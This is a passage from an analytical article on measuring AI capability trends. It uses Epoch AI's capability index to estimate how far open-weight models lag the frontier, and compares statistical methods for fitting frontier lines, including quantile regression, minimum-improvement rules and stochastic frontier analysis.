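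In Epoch AI's December 2025 table, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-Thinking, released on 25 July 2025, scores 145.3, a record for open-weight models. The best model available that day, OpenAI's o3-pro, scores 148.8, a gap of 3.5 points. The first model to pass 145.3 was o3, on 16 April, so the open-weight record lagged by 100 days.

Similar gaps in score can correspond to very different lags in time. When DeepSeek-R1 came out in January 2025, it trailed the best model, o1, by just under three points, but its lag was only 34 days. o1 had raised the record by almost six points the month before, and R1 scored about halfway between the old record and o1's score.

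The lag and the gap also change between open-weight releases. The lag grows by one day every day until a better open-weight model appears, and the gap widens whenever a closed model sets a record. No later open-weight model in the December table beats Qwen3-235B-Thinking. By 18 November 2025, when Gemini 3 Pro came out, the gap had grown to 8.7 points and the lag to 216 days. The lag is therefore usually shorter when measured on open-weight release days than when averaged over every day.

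### A steeper line that stays behind

In the December table, the best open-weight score rose from 109.0 (Meta's LLaMA-65B, February 2023) to 145.3 (Qwen3-235B-Thinking), or about 15 points a year. The overall maximum rose about 10.5 points a year from GPT-4 to Gemini 3 Pro. These rates use only the first and last points of each series, and the two series cover different dates. Between the releases of LLaMA-65B and Qwen3-235B-Thinking, the overall maximum rose about 12.5 points a year.

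Even that comparison depends on the start date. When LLaMA-65B came out, the best model in the table was GPT-3.5, at 118.6. Eighteen days later, GPT-4 raised the maximum to 125.8. If both series start on GPT-4's release date instead, the overall maximum rises 9.7 points a year and the open-weight maximum rises 15.3.

LLaMA-65B's score is also uncertain, with an interval from 89.8 to 113.6. Depending on where the score falls in that interval, the open-weight slope could be anywhere from 13 to 23 points a year. A least-squares line through all 15 open-weight record-setters depends less on that one score and rises 14.8 points a year.

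A follower can improve faster than the leader because it has a distance to make up. Suppose the frontier rises steadily by $b$ points a year and open-weight models follow with a lag of $L$ years. The gap is then $bL$, and the slope of the open-weight line is

$$b\left(1 - \frac{dL}{dt}\right)$$

If open-weight models trail the frontier by a constant lag, the two trend lines are parallel. If the frontier rises 12 points a year and the lag shrinks from twelve months to four over two years, the open-weight line rises 16 points a year but still ends four points below the frontier. The open-weight line can't stay steeper indefinitely, because once the lag reaches zero, open-weight models must either become the frontier or slow to its pace.

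Extending both lines until they cross therefore gives a poor forecast. At 15 and 10.5 points a year, the 3.5-point gap would have closed in early May 2026. But in Epoch AI's September 2026 table, the best open-weight model as of early May, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, was 10.7 points behind GPT-5.5 Pro.

Seven organisations set the 15 records on the open-weight line: Meta, Stability AI, 01.AI, Mistral AI, Microsoft, DeepSeek and Alibaba. The line therefore doesn't track one group of researchers getting better, and part of its slope comes from stronger developers starting to release their weights. Developers can also stop releasing the weights of new models. Meta set three of the 15 records, but its Muse Spark, released in April 2026, is available only through the company's own service.

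### How far behind are open-weight models?

In October 2025, Epoch AI put the average lag at three months and the average gap at about seven points. In its May 2026 update, which covers January to May, it put them at four months and eight points (90% interval 7 to 11).

For the update, Epoch took the best open-weight model on each day and found the most recent date on which the record-holder wasn't significantly better. It compared the two models in many resampled versions of the index. If the open-weight model scored higher in at least 5% of them, Epoch counted it as having caught up. When Epoch instead required the open-weight model's central score to be higher, the average lag rose from four months to six.

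The stricter figure fits the eight-point gap better, because the frontier has recently risen about 14 points a year and would take almost seven months to gain eight points. The October figures have the same mismatch, since a seven-point gap and a three-month lag would imply a frontier rising 28 points a year, about twice its real pace.

The 5% rule in effect adds a couple of points to open-weight models' scores, and it adds more when the scores have larger errors. Less precise tests would therefore make open-weight models look closer to the frontier. Four months is best read as the shortest lag consistent with the data, and six months as the central estimate.

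But a strict rule makes individual lags unstable. In Epoch's May data, Z.ai's GLM-5.1 (April 2026) scores 149.94, just below GPT-5's 150, so its strict lag is eight months. In the September table, GLM-5.1 scores 150.85, above both GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro. The first model above it is now Gemini 3 Pro, so a change of less than one point cuts the lag to four and a half months.

The gap is steadier, though it also changes when Epoch refits the index. With the September scores, the average gap for the same five months is 9.2 points instead of 8, mainly because GPT-5.5 Pro's score rose from 159.4 to 161.7.

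The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a longer lag in May 2026. It estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, released the month before, was about eight months behind the frontier and roughly level with GPT-5. CAISI's statistical model resembles the one behind the ECI, but it uses results on individual questions, and the chance of success rises equally sharply with capability on every question. CAISI gave equal weight to five domains: cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It fitted the model to 35 AI systems and 16 benchmarks.

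CAISI's estimate agrees with the ECI when both are applied to the same model under the same rule. DeepSeek V4 Pro scores 149.2 in the September table, a level that GPT-5 first passed eight and a half months before DeepSeek's release. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model released four days before DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored higher on the ECI and had a strict lag of only five months. CAISI also compares American models with Chinese ones rather than closed models with open ones. These comparisons usually involve the same models, but they would differ if a Chinese company kept its best model closed or an American company released the weights of its best model.

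### One model, seven lags

Several groups tested GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released with open weights on 16 June 2026, so differences between their estimates of its lag can't come from the choice of model. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives an overall result and a separate one for cybersecurity.

The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* uses two kinds of cybersecurity test. Models had five attempts at each of 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program. They also attacked simulated computer networks without human help. One of these attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

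*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives a general estimate based on the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a testing company.

| Test of GLM-5.2 | Closed model at about the same level | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai's own coding results | Between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | 0.6 to 2 |
| Intelligence Index (yaroslavvb) | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 |
| Cybersecurity (CAISI) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.3 |
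| Narrow cybersecurity tasks (UK AISI) | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3 Codex | 4.3 |
| Overall capability (CAISI) | GPT-5.2 | 6.1 |
| Simulated network attacks (UK AISI) | Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.7 |
| ECI, strict rule (Epoch AI) | Gemini 3 Pro (first to score higher) | 6.9 |

A developer's own results give the shortest lag. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, DeepSeek V4 Pro was about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. CAISI found a lag of eight months, largely because it used different tests. It had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it couldn't pick ones that made the model look weak.

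Part of the reason may be that developers tune their models to public tests. Epoch AI cites evidence that open-weight models do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers work harder to raise public scores. CAISI's software results fit this explanation. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public test, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 74% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 79%. On PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps private, DeepSeek scored 44% and Claude scored 60%.

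That doesn't prove tuning, because the two tests differ in more than secrecy. PortBench asks models to rewrite whole programs in another programming language, while SWE-Bench asks them to fix reported bugs in existing code. Easy tests also hide differences between models. On one of CAISI's mathematics benchmarks, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 97% and GPT-5.5 scored 100%. A set with many such benchmarks makes the lag look short even if no one has tuned models to them.

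GLM-5.2's lag is longer on the network attacks than on the narrow tasks. This could mean that open-weight models are weaker at long chains of actions than at single steps. UK AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has far fewer networks than narrow tasks. It also didn't try to get the best possible performance out of the open-weight models, so it probably overstated their lag slightly.

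METR's time horizons also test longer work, and they too suggest a longer lag than the ECI does, in this case for an earlier model. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking (November 2025) has a horizon of 54 minutes in Epoch AI's copy of the data, below the 56 minutes of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is more than eight months older. Kimi's lag on the ECI in the same table is under seven months. However, its horizon has an interval from 25 to 98 minutes, so the difference in lag could be due to chance.

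Selection bias can also lengthen the measured lag between closed and open models. If testers evaluate more closed models than open ones, a closed model is more likely to pass a given score early by chance.

### Is the lag shrinking?

UK AISI found that the cybersecurity lag had narrowed from 6–10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025 to 4–7 months for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the cybersecurity lag of the newer GLM-5.3 at 6–7 months. It put the lag on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly at about 7 months. Epoch's estimate of the general lag had risen from 3 months to 4. These results come from different tests, models and rules, so they don't show a clear trend.

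Lag estimates also describe only the past. Claude Opus 4.6's lead over open-weight models lasted four months, until GLM-5.2 matched it, but we can't tell from that how long newer closed models will stay ahead. UK AISI makes this point about Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which in April 2026 brought some of the largest jumps in cybersecurity ability that it had seen. Such a jump immediately widens the capability gap, but it affects the lag only as open-weight models try to catch up.

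Unreleased models have a similar effect, and Epoch gives them as another reason its estimates may be too low. Adding one to the top of the chart would immediately widen the gap but leave GLM-5.2's lag unchanged, because GLM-5.2 would still match the same older model.

A single release can also change the size of the gap. On the day GLM-5.2 came out, it was 10.5 points behind Claude Fable 5, with a strict lag of almost seven months. A month later, Moonshot's Kimi K3 cut the gap to 5.2 points and the lag to 4.4 months.

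Kimi K3 first became available through Moonshot's service on 16 July. The company planned to release the weights by 27 July, and TechInformed reports that it has since done so. Measuring the lag from the release of the weights could therefore add up to 11 days. The improvement wasn't equal across skills. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found the model significantly below the newest frontier models in cybersecurity.

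### Trends for one developer

In Epoch AI's September table, OpenAI's best score rose about 11.4 points a year, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026. Anthropic's rose about 14.7 points a year, from Claude 2 in July 2023 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Anthropic's rate was higher largely because Anthropic started from a lower score. Claude 2 scored 6.7 points below GPT-4, and Fable 5 scored 0.8 points above GPT-5.5 Pro.

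By February 2024, the two companies were almost level, with Claude 3 Opus at 126.5 and GPT-4 at 126.2. From then until Fable 5's release, Anthropic's best score rose 15.8 points a year and OpenAI's rose 15.6. But if the comparison ends with Claude Opus 4.8, released 12 days before Fable 5, Anthropic's rate drops to 13.9 and OpenAI's is 15.8. Neither result is strong evidence that one company has been improving faster than the other.

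A developer trend holds some things roughly constant, because successive models from one company share much of their data, training methods and staff. A benchmark that suits a company's style of model raises all of that company's scores, so it has little effect on the slope. A change in who leads the field can't affect the trend. But the company's spending on computation can grow a great deal over the period, so a developer trend doesn't isolate the effect of better methods.

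Companies also sell models at several sizes and prices. Anthropic has three long-running lines, from the small Haiku to the large Opus. The slopes below again use end points only.

| Line | First model in the table | Latest model in the table | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku | Claude 3 Haiku, 117.5 (March 2024) | Claude Haiku 4.5, 143.0 (October 2025) | 15.8 |
| Sonnet | Claude 3 Sonnet, 119.8 (February 2024) | Claude Sonnet 5, 155.9 (June 2026) | 15.5 |
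| Opus | Claude 3 Opus, 126.5 (February 2024) | Claude Opus 5, 161.6 (July 2026) | 14.6 |

The three lines have similar slopes at different levels, and a fit to any one of them gives about 15 points a year. A fit that starts with a small model and ends with a large one is steeper. The line from Claude 3 Haiku to Claude Opus 5, for example, rises 18.5 points a year. The mix of models changes along that line, which also steepened the trend through all released models, but here all the models come from one company.

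A trend fitted only to Anthropic's top line, Opus, can miss the company's best model. Anthropic released no new Opus model for almost 15 months after Claude 3 Opus. For most of that time its best model was a Sonnet, so an Opus-only trend would leave out the improvement before May 2025. Claude Fable 5, which has Anthropic's highest score in the table, belongs to none of the three lines.

Version numbers are no more reliable as a guide. GPT-5.4 Pro scores 158.6 and GPT-5.4 Nano 146.3, a difference of about 12 points. GPT-5.5 Instant, from May 2026, scores 143.6, below the original GPT-5 from nine months earlier. A later version of the same model can also score lower. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 scores more than four points below the March version.

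Release habits affect a developer's trend most over short periods. OpenAI took 392 days to release a model that beat GPT-4's score, whereas Anthropic released four versions of Opus in the six months to May 2026. If a company saves its improvements for a big release instead of releasing each one, its recent trend has fewer points and can look flat until that release.

### Choosing models by name

In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) projected AI capabilities to 2030 from METR's data on the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. For the fitted line, they selected the 10 of 32 models whose names in the data file contained "gpt".

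The rule selects ten models of very different kinds, including flagships such as GPT-4 and GPT-5, three later versions of GPT-4, the older GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct and the open-weight gpt-oss-120b. In Epoch AI's copy of METR's data, gpt-oss-120b has a 50% time horizon of 42 minutes, while GPT-5, released two days later, has a horizon of 137 minutes.

The rule also misses some of OpenAI's most important models. GPT-3 is absent because the file lists it as "davinci-002". The rule also leaves out o1-preview, o1 and o3, which held OpenAI's best time horizons from September 2024 until GPT-5 came out.

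None of this changed the doubling time much. O'Neill and colleagues report about seven months for the GPT models and 6.8 months (95% interval 6.0 to 7.8) for all 32. Much of the agreement comes from GPT-2, which dates from 2019 and has a horizon of a few seconds. In a fit to the 50% horizons of the same ten models, GPT-2 accounts for about two-thirds of the sum of squared distances from the average date, the denominator in the slope formula. Because GPT-2 has so much influence on the slope, leaving out gpt-oss-120b changes the doubling time by less than a tenth of a month.

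The choice of which models to fit matters more over a shorter period. The fits below start with GPT-4 and use the 50% horizons and release dates in Epoch's copy.

| OpenAI models from March 2023 to November 2025 | Number | Doubling time in months | Fitted horizon on 19 November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name contains "gpt" | 9 | 5.3 | 101 minutes |
| Same, without gpt-oss-120b | 8 | 5.1 | 119 minutes |
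| Same, also without GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | 7 | 6.0 | 108 minutes |
| Models that set a company record | 7 | 6.1 | 164 minutes |

GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct makes the by-name trend too steep. It is an early, weak model, and Epoch's copy lists its release date as six months after GPT-4's. gpt-oss-120b flattens the trend because it is a late model well below OpenAI's best. The two errors partly cancel, but only by chance.

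Without those two models, the by-name fit has almost the same doubling time as the fit to company records, but its line is still much too low at the end. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released on 19 November 2025, has a measured horizon of 162 minutes. The line through company records gives 164 minutes for that date, and the by-name line gives 108. The by-name series stays between 5 and 9 minutes from March 2023 to November 2024 and then jumps to more than two hours, because the models with horizons in between had names beginning with "o". A straight line fitted across that jump passes below the newest models.

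The line for the company records also fits much better, accounting for 97% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, compared with 73% for the nine models chosen by name. Epoch AI's "named releases", the set it uses to check its findings on acceleration, are less affected by this problem because Epoch picks out each company's mainline models instead of searching model names for a word.

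## Can a fit use every model and still describe the top?

Quantile regression uses every model in a dataset to fit a line with a chosen share of them, such as 98%, below it. This works well with thousands of models. Epoch AI's index has about 230, so a 98% line depends on a handful of top scores, much as a frontier trend does. A 90% line depends on more scores, but it describes a lower tier of models and moves when the mix of weak models changes.

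### How quantile regression works

Least squares puts a line through the middle of the data because it penalises misses above and below the line equally. Bassett and Koenker (1978), in *Regression Quantiles*, proposed a family of fits that can weight the two kinds of miss differently. If $r$ is a model's score minus the line's value on its release date, the penalty is

$$\rho_\tau(r) = \max\big(\tau r,\ (\tau - 1)r\big)$$

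This function is called the pinball loss. The number $\tau$ is the share of models that should lie below the line. At $\tau = 0.98$, a model one point above the line adds 0.98 to the total penalty, and a model one point below it adds 0.02. A model above the line therefore adds 49 times as much as a model the same distance below it.

Suppose 100 models come out on one day and the analyst wants a single 98% level for them. If three models lie above the current level, raising it by one point reduces their total penalty by 3 × 0.98 = 2.94 and adds 97 × 0.02 = 1.94 for the models below, so the level should go up. If only one model lies above, raising the level removes 0.98 and adds 1.98, so it should come down. With two models above and 98 below, the reduction and the increase are both 1.96, so the level stays where it is.

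The same balance holds for a sloping line. Koenker (2017), in *Quantile regression 40 years on*, shows that a fit with $p$ coefficients normally passes exactly through $p$ of the points. The number of points below it, $N$, satisfies

$$\frac{N}{n} \le \tau \le \frac{N+p}{n}$$

A straight line has two coefficients, so it passes through two models. How far the other models lie from the line does not affect the fit, so if a model above the line had scored ten points more, the line would not move. It moves only if a model on it changes score or another model crosses it.

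A quantile also avoids one cause of the maximum's upward bias, because the 98th percentile of the underlying distribution does not depend on how many models developers release.

### A boundary fitted to thousands of models

Zhang and colleagues used quantile regression to estimate the score developers can reach with a given amount of training compute. Their horizontal axis is the logarithm of the compute used to train the base model, not the release date. Each point is a model after post-training, the further training that teaches a base model to follow instructions or reason.

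They combined about 5,000 existing results, mostly from Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, with more than 2,000 models that they tested themselves. The six benchmarks cover instruction following (IFEval), hard mathematics (MATH Lvl 5), graduate-level science (GPQA), multi-step reasoning (BBH and MuSR) and broad knowledge (MMLU-Pro). For each one, they fitted a 98% boundary with an S-shaped curve:

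$$q(z) = y_0 + L\,\sigma(a + \beta z)$$

Here $z$ is the log of training compute, $y_0$ is the floor, and $y_0 + L$ is the ceiling. Because $\beta$ can't be negative, more compute never lowers the boundary. At $10^{24}$ operations, the fitted boundary is 83% on IFEval, 54% on MATH Lvl 5 and 42% on GPQA.

To test whether the boundary lasts, they divided the leaderboard models into four periods, the first ending in June 2024 and the last in March 2025. They fitted the curve to one period and calculated the share of models in the next period that fell below it. The coverage error is the difference between that share and 98%. The S-curve's average error on the following period was 2.2 percentage points, compared with 2.4 for a more flexible curve and 3.6 for a flat line that ignored compute.

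On BBH, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MuSR, the coverage error stayed within two percentage points in every period. Since the boundary is meant to have 2% of models above it, an error in that range allows anything from no models above it to twice as many as intended. There can also be few models at the top. The base models that Zhang and colleagues list for the first period account for 436 models, and 2% of 436 is about nine.

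Mathematics was the main exception. Later models kept beating the MATH Lvl 5 boundary fitted to earlier ones, and the boundary moved up mostly at the high-compute end. The pattern on IFEval was similar but weaker. During this period, better methods seem to have improved performance at fixed compute a lot in mathematics but only a little on the other four tasks.

Zhang and colleagues also explain why they didn't fit a curve to the highest score at each level of compute. The number of models per level is uneven and changes over time, so a higher maximum could reflect more attempts rather than better models. Unlike a curve through the maxima, a quantile curve also predicts that 2% of models will lie above it, which later data can contradict.

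Outliers are another reason. One model built on Llama 3.2 1B, with "Benchmaxx" in its name, scored 83% on BBH and 48% on MATH Lvl 5. The next-best models with the same base scored 36% and 8%. Zhang and colleagues didn't investigate the cause, but they note that other developers usually reproduce a real improvement, whereas an isolated high score may come from overfitting or leaked test questions.

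Finally, they argue that people planning a training run want to know what a competent team can reliably achieve, rather than what the luckiest team once achieved. But someone who wants to know what the most capable AI can do needs to look at the best model, even if no other developer can match it.

The boundary describes only the models that people submitted or that Zhang and colleagues chose to test. They acknowledge that the true boundary is higher than their estimate if an under-represented family of models does consistently better at the same compute. Developers built more than 600 of the leaderboard models on Llama 3 8B alone, so "the top 2%" is the top 2% of a population made up largely of modified small models.

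One of their fits does include release dates, estimating the 98% boundary as a function of model size and time. For models with 13 billion parameters, the boundary rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end on MATH Lvl 5, and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. So the method can measure progress over time if it has enough models. In the much smaller public datasets of frontier models, scores rose clearly with compute on GPQA Diamond but not on two mathematics tests.

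### Does the method carry over to dated frontier scores?

Epoch AI's September 2026 table has 226 models from GPT-4 onwards. A straight 98% line fitted to their ECI scores by release date rises 13.6 points a year, the same as a least-squares line through the 18 overall records. It passes through the June 2023 version of GPT-4 and Claude Fable 5. Only four models lie above it: the original GPT-4, o1, o3 and GPT-5.5 Pro. The other 220 lie below it and affect it only through their number and release dates.

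The 98% line is still less sensitive to some choices than a record series is. Adding the four LLaMA models from February 2023 doesn't change it, whereas starting the non-reasoning record series with LLaMA-65B raised the slope of that series from 6.4 to 9.8. Leaving out either of the two 2023 versions of GPT-4 raises the slope of the 98% line only from 13.6 to 14.0.

A 90% line through the same models rises 15.0 points a year and has 22 models above it. The line stood at 160.7 on the day Claude Fable 5 came out, almost two points below the 98% line. The coverage test that Zhang and colleagues used shows that a straight line has the wrong shape here. None of the 36 models released from February to August 2024 is above the 90% line, but 11 of the 67 released between o1-mini and GPT-5 are.

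For a high quantile, Chernozhukov, Fernández-Val and Kaji (2016), in *Extremal Quantile Regression*, suggest at least 30 expected points beyond the quantile for each coefficient before relying on the usual normal approximation for errors. A straight line has two coefficients, so it would need 600 models at the 90% level and 3,000 at the 98% level. *Nonparametric smoothing for extremal quantile regression with heavy tailed distributions* (2019) gives a lower threshold of 15 to 20 points in total if the horizontal axis is continuous, as dates are. By that standard, the ECI has enough models for a 90% line, but a 98% line would need 750 to 1,000.

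With fewer models, an analyst can still fit the line but needs other methods to judge its error. Chernozhukov and colleagues warn that the ordinary bootstrap, which resamples the data points, doesn't work for extreme quantiles. They recommend methods based on extreme value theory. The analyst can also estimate a less extreme quantile and extrapolate upwards, but the answer then depends on the assumed shape of the tail.

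Taking a separate quantile for each quarter avoids forcing the trend into a straight line, but each quarter has far too few models to estimate a 98% quantile. The table has 24 releases from April to June 2026, so the expected number above the 98% quantile is 0.48. Lowering the level below the best of the 24 scores would add 0.98 per point to the quantile loss and subtract only 23 × 0.02 = 0.46, so the 98% quantile is the maximum. The same is true of any group with fewer than 50 models. The 90% quantile for the same quarter is the third-highest score, GPT-5.5's 158.7.

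Weak models can change even a high quantile. If ten more models with scores around 130 joined the spring 2026 group, its 90% quantile would drop from the third-highest score to the fourth, a fall of 0.9 points. The average would fall by about six. With 24 more weak models, the quantile would be the fifth-highest score, 155.9. In general, if $m$ weak models join $n$ others, evenly spread over time, the 90% line becomes the line that had been at

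$$1 - 0.1\,\frac{n+m}{n}$$

so doubling a dataset with weak models turns its 90% line into its old 80% line.

This affects the slope because the early ECI data include so many small models. The 90% quantile rose from 114.7 in spring 2023 to 158.7 in spring 2026, or 14.7 points a year. Without its ten small models, the spring 2023 group would have had a 90% quantile of 121.9, the score of the June version of GPT-4, and the rise would have been about 12 points a year. Testers' choices about which weak models to include can therefore change a 90% trend by more than two points a year.

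Measurement error is a smaller problem. Random errors spread the scores out, which raises a high quantile. If the true scores in spring 2026 followed a bell curve, the errors would raise the 90% quantile by only about 0.2 points.

### The best few models, or every model near the record

An analyst can also fix the number of models instead of the share. For example, a top-three series averages the three highest model scores so far at each date. Weak releases can't affect it, and averaging reduces the effect of luck. If four models are equally capable and their errors have a standard deviation of $s$, the best score is on average $1.03s$ too high, but the average of the top three is only $0.34s$ too high.

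The table below compares this series with the others at the end of June each year. The last two rows cover only the models released in the preceding three months.

| Series | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Points a year, 2023–26 | Points a year, 2024–26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record | 126.2 | 130.0 | 147.5 | 162.5 | 12.1 | 16.2 |
| Average of top three so far | 120.9 | 128.8 | 147.0 | 161.0 | 13.3 | 16.1 |
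| 90% quantile of the quarter | 114.7 | 128.8 | 146.4 | 158.7 | 14.7 | 14.9 |
| Average of the quarter | 97.2 | 120.0 | 139.9 | 150.9 | 17.9 | 15.5 |

Most of the difference in slope between the record and the top-three average comes from starting the fit in 2023, as with the trend through all models. From 2024 onwards, the two slopes are almost the same.

The main weakness of a top-three series is that its models may be near-duplicates. In June 2025 the top three were o3-pro, o3 and o4-mini, all from OpenAI, and they probably share some of their errors. An analyst could avoid this by allowing only one model per developer. The average of the three leading developers' best models rose 14.2 points a year from 2023 to 2026. But the third model in 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, was almost eight points behind Claude Fable 5, so this series partly measures how far the third-placed company has fallen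 behind.

Another version picks the best models released in each period instead of the best so far. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), which uses thousands of workers' evaluations of AI on labour-market tasks, defines frontier models this way and reports qualitatively similar results under other definitions. Unlike a record series, such a series can fall if a period's best model is worse than the previous period's. However, the analyst has to choose the period length, and a short period may contain no strong releases.

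A margin rule keeps every model that comes close to the record. From GPT-4 onward, 35 models in Epoch AI's table either set a new record or came within two points of the standing one at release. A line through them rises 14.2 points a year, compared with 13.6 for the 18 record-setting models alone. The wider set includes GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, which both narrowly missed the record in July 2026 and would be left out of a records-only fit.

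But the rule still produces close calls, now at the two-point limit instead of at the record. GPT-5.4, released the same day as GPT-5.4 Pro, missed the limit by 0.06 points. The limit also depends on the record-holder's score, so if that score is too high by luck, equally capable models may fall outside the limit.

### Ignoring small improvements

The opposite approach requires a minimum improvement before accepting a new record. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposes such a rule for machine-learning competitions, where contestants submit many programs and see a score after each. They can use those scores to fit the quirks of the test set, so the best score on the leaderboard gradually overstates how well the program would do on new data.

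The Ladder limits what contestants can learn. It compares each new submission's error rate with the current best. If the new rate is lower by more than a set step, the Ladder rounds it to a multiple of the step and publishes it as the new best. Otherwise, the contestant sees only the old best. The aim is to keep the published best score close to the true performance of the best submission so far, not to measure every submission accurately.

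Blum and Hardt proved that with $n$ test items and $k$ submissions, a suitable step keeps the leaderboard's error, with high probability, within the order of

$$\left(\frac{\log(kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3}$$

however cleverly contestants use the feedback. With the usual practice of publishing every score, the error can grow in proportion to $\sqrt{k}$. They also designed a version that needs no preset step because it accepts only statistically significant improvements. In a simulated attack, it had only a small bias while the standard leaderboard's accuracy fell quickly. On real submissions to a Kaggle competition, where there was little overfitting to prevent, it gave almost the same leaderboard as Kaggle's own.

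The protection weakens if contestants have many accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) concludes that something like the Ladder is inevitable, but finds that the number of test items needed for a given accuracy grows roughly in proportion to the number of accounts. A public AI benchmark resembles that case because many developers test many models, and it usually publishes every score. Applying a minimum step to the finished list of scores can therefore remove doubtful records but can't undo any earlier tuning to the test.

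The next table applies the step to the unrounded scores of Epoch AI's 13 record-setting reasoning models. A model counts as a new record only if it beats the last accepted record by more than the step.

| Minimum improvement | Records that drop out | Records left | Points a year | Accepted record on 13 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 13 | 14.2 | Claude Fable 5, 162.5 |
| 1 point | o3-pro, GPT-5 Pro, Claude Fable 5 | 10 | 14.1 | GPT-5.5 Pro, 161.7 |
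| 2 points | Also Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.3 Codex | 8 | 14.2 | GPT-5.5 Pro, 161.7 |
| 4 points | Also GPT-5, GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | 13.8 | GPT-5.4 Pro, 158.6 |

Among the non-reasoning models, a one-point step removes Claude 3 Opus and the December 2024 version of Gemini 2.0 Flash. The non-reasoning trend then rises 5.9 points a year instead of 6.4.

The slope of the reasoning trend barely depends on the step, which is good evidence that the slope isn't due to doubtful records. The step affects the current level more. Recent top scores have errors of almost two points each, so if the errors are independent, two models have to differ by about four points for the difference to be statistically significant. With a step that large, the accepted record in August 2026 would still have been GPT-5.4 Pro from March, almost four points below the highest score in the table. Claude Fable 5 would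 have fallen 0.07 points short of being accepted.

A minimum step also makes the accepted scores more inflated. In the earlier example of a lucky record-holder and a new model that is truly one point better, a one-point step cuts the new model's chance of setting a record from 31% to 16%. The scores that do pass then overstate the model's true score by an average of 3.1 points instead of 2.3, because only luckier scores can pass.

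### Separating a shortfall from noise

Economists face a similar problem when they estimate the most that a firm could produce from given inputs. A simple approach treats the best firms as the frontier and every shortfall as inefficiency. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) applied one such method, data envelopment analysis, to the prices and quality of 318 AI models. Only two models were on the frontier, both made by Liquid and priced at $0.01 per million tokens. The average efficiency score was 0.087, so by this measure the typical model cost 11.5 times as much as it needed to.

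This shows how much a frontier without an error term can depend on one or two extreme points. The method assumes that quality scales in proportion to price, so a very cheap model with modest quality sets the standard for all the others. Anthropic's models had an average efficiency of only 0.04, even though buyers who need a highly capable model can't replace it with several weak ones.

Stochastic frontier analysis, which Aigner, Lovell and Schmidt introduced in 1977, adds random error. For AI models with scores $y_i$ and release dates $t_i$, it would take the form

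$$y_i = f(t_i) + v_i - u_i$$

Here $f$ is the frontier, $v_i$ is measurement error, which can be positive or negative, and $u_i$ is the model's true shortfall from the frontier, which can't be negative. Every model helps to estimate the frontier, and a model can score above it by luck without pulling the estimate all the way up to that score. But the analyst sees only the combined effect of $v_i$ and $u_i$, and has to assume a distribution for the shortfalls, such as half of a bell curve, to separate them. That assumption is hard to justify when the population includes both flagships and deliberately small models, and a different one can give a different frontier.

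The closest uses in AI borrow parts of this method. *Sloth* (Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues, 2024) takes its equation for how skills grow with model size and training data from stochastic frontier analysis. Each family of models, such as Llama 3, has its own efficiency at turning those inputs into skill, but all families share the same rates of improvement. One small model is therefore enough to estimate a family's efficiency and predict how its larger models will perform. Across 12 benchmarks, these predictions were competitive with or better than those of earlier methods. However, *Sloth* fits typical performance, close to the median, and doesn't separate noise from shortfall, so it predicts what a family will achieve rather than the best that any developer could.

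Mertens and colleagues include a similar term for each model's own efficiency, after accounting for compute, developer and release period. On MATH Lvl 5, a model at the 10th percentile of this efficiency would need 186 times as much compute to match one at the 90th. Some of that range must be noise or tuning to the test, so the model that ranks as most efficient is probably less efficient than it looks.

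*Sloth* gains precision by sharing information between models. Shrinkage uses the same idea to correct individual scores, by pulling each one towards an expected value $m$:

$$\hat y_i = m + \frac{V}{V + s_i^2}\,(y_i - m)$$

$V$ is the variance of true scores around $m$, and $s_i$ is the error in model $i$'s score. Less certain scores move further toward $m$. If $m$ is the spring 2026 average of 150.9 and the spread in true scores is about 5.7 points, Claude Fable 5 drops from 162.5 to 161.3 and GPT-5.5 Pro from 161.7 to 160.7. Fable 5's lead narrows from 0.8 points to 0.5.

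The correction is only as good as the choice of $m$. Shrinking Fable 5's score towards the average release treats the model as a random draw from a group that includes Gemma 4 31B, even though a new Anthropic flagship would be expected to score higher than average. Shrinkage overcorrected for the same reason in Møllersen and Holsbø's simulation of classifiers with unequal ability. The previous flagship trend would be a more realistic $m$, but it would pull each new score towards the old trend and partly hide any real change in the pace of progress.

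## Do findings about acceleration and forecasts depend on the model set?

Researchers who track leading models have found that AI progress sped up in 2024, and the finding holds for most choices of leading models. Results for the average release depend much more on which models are included. In one dataset, the fit shows either a large speed-up or almost none, depending on whether it includes nine models from before 2023. Forecasts are also sensitive to these choices.

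### Seventeen records and a bend in 2024

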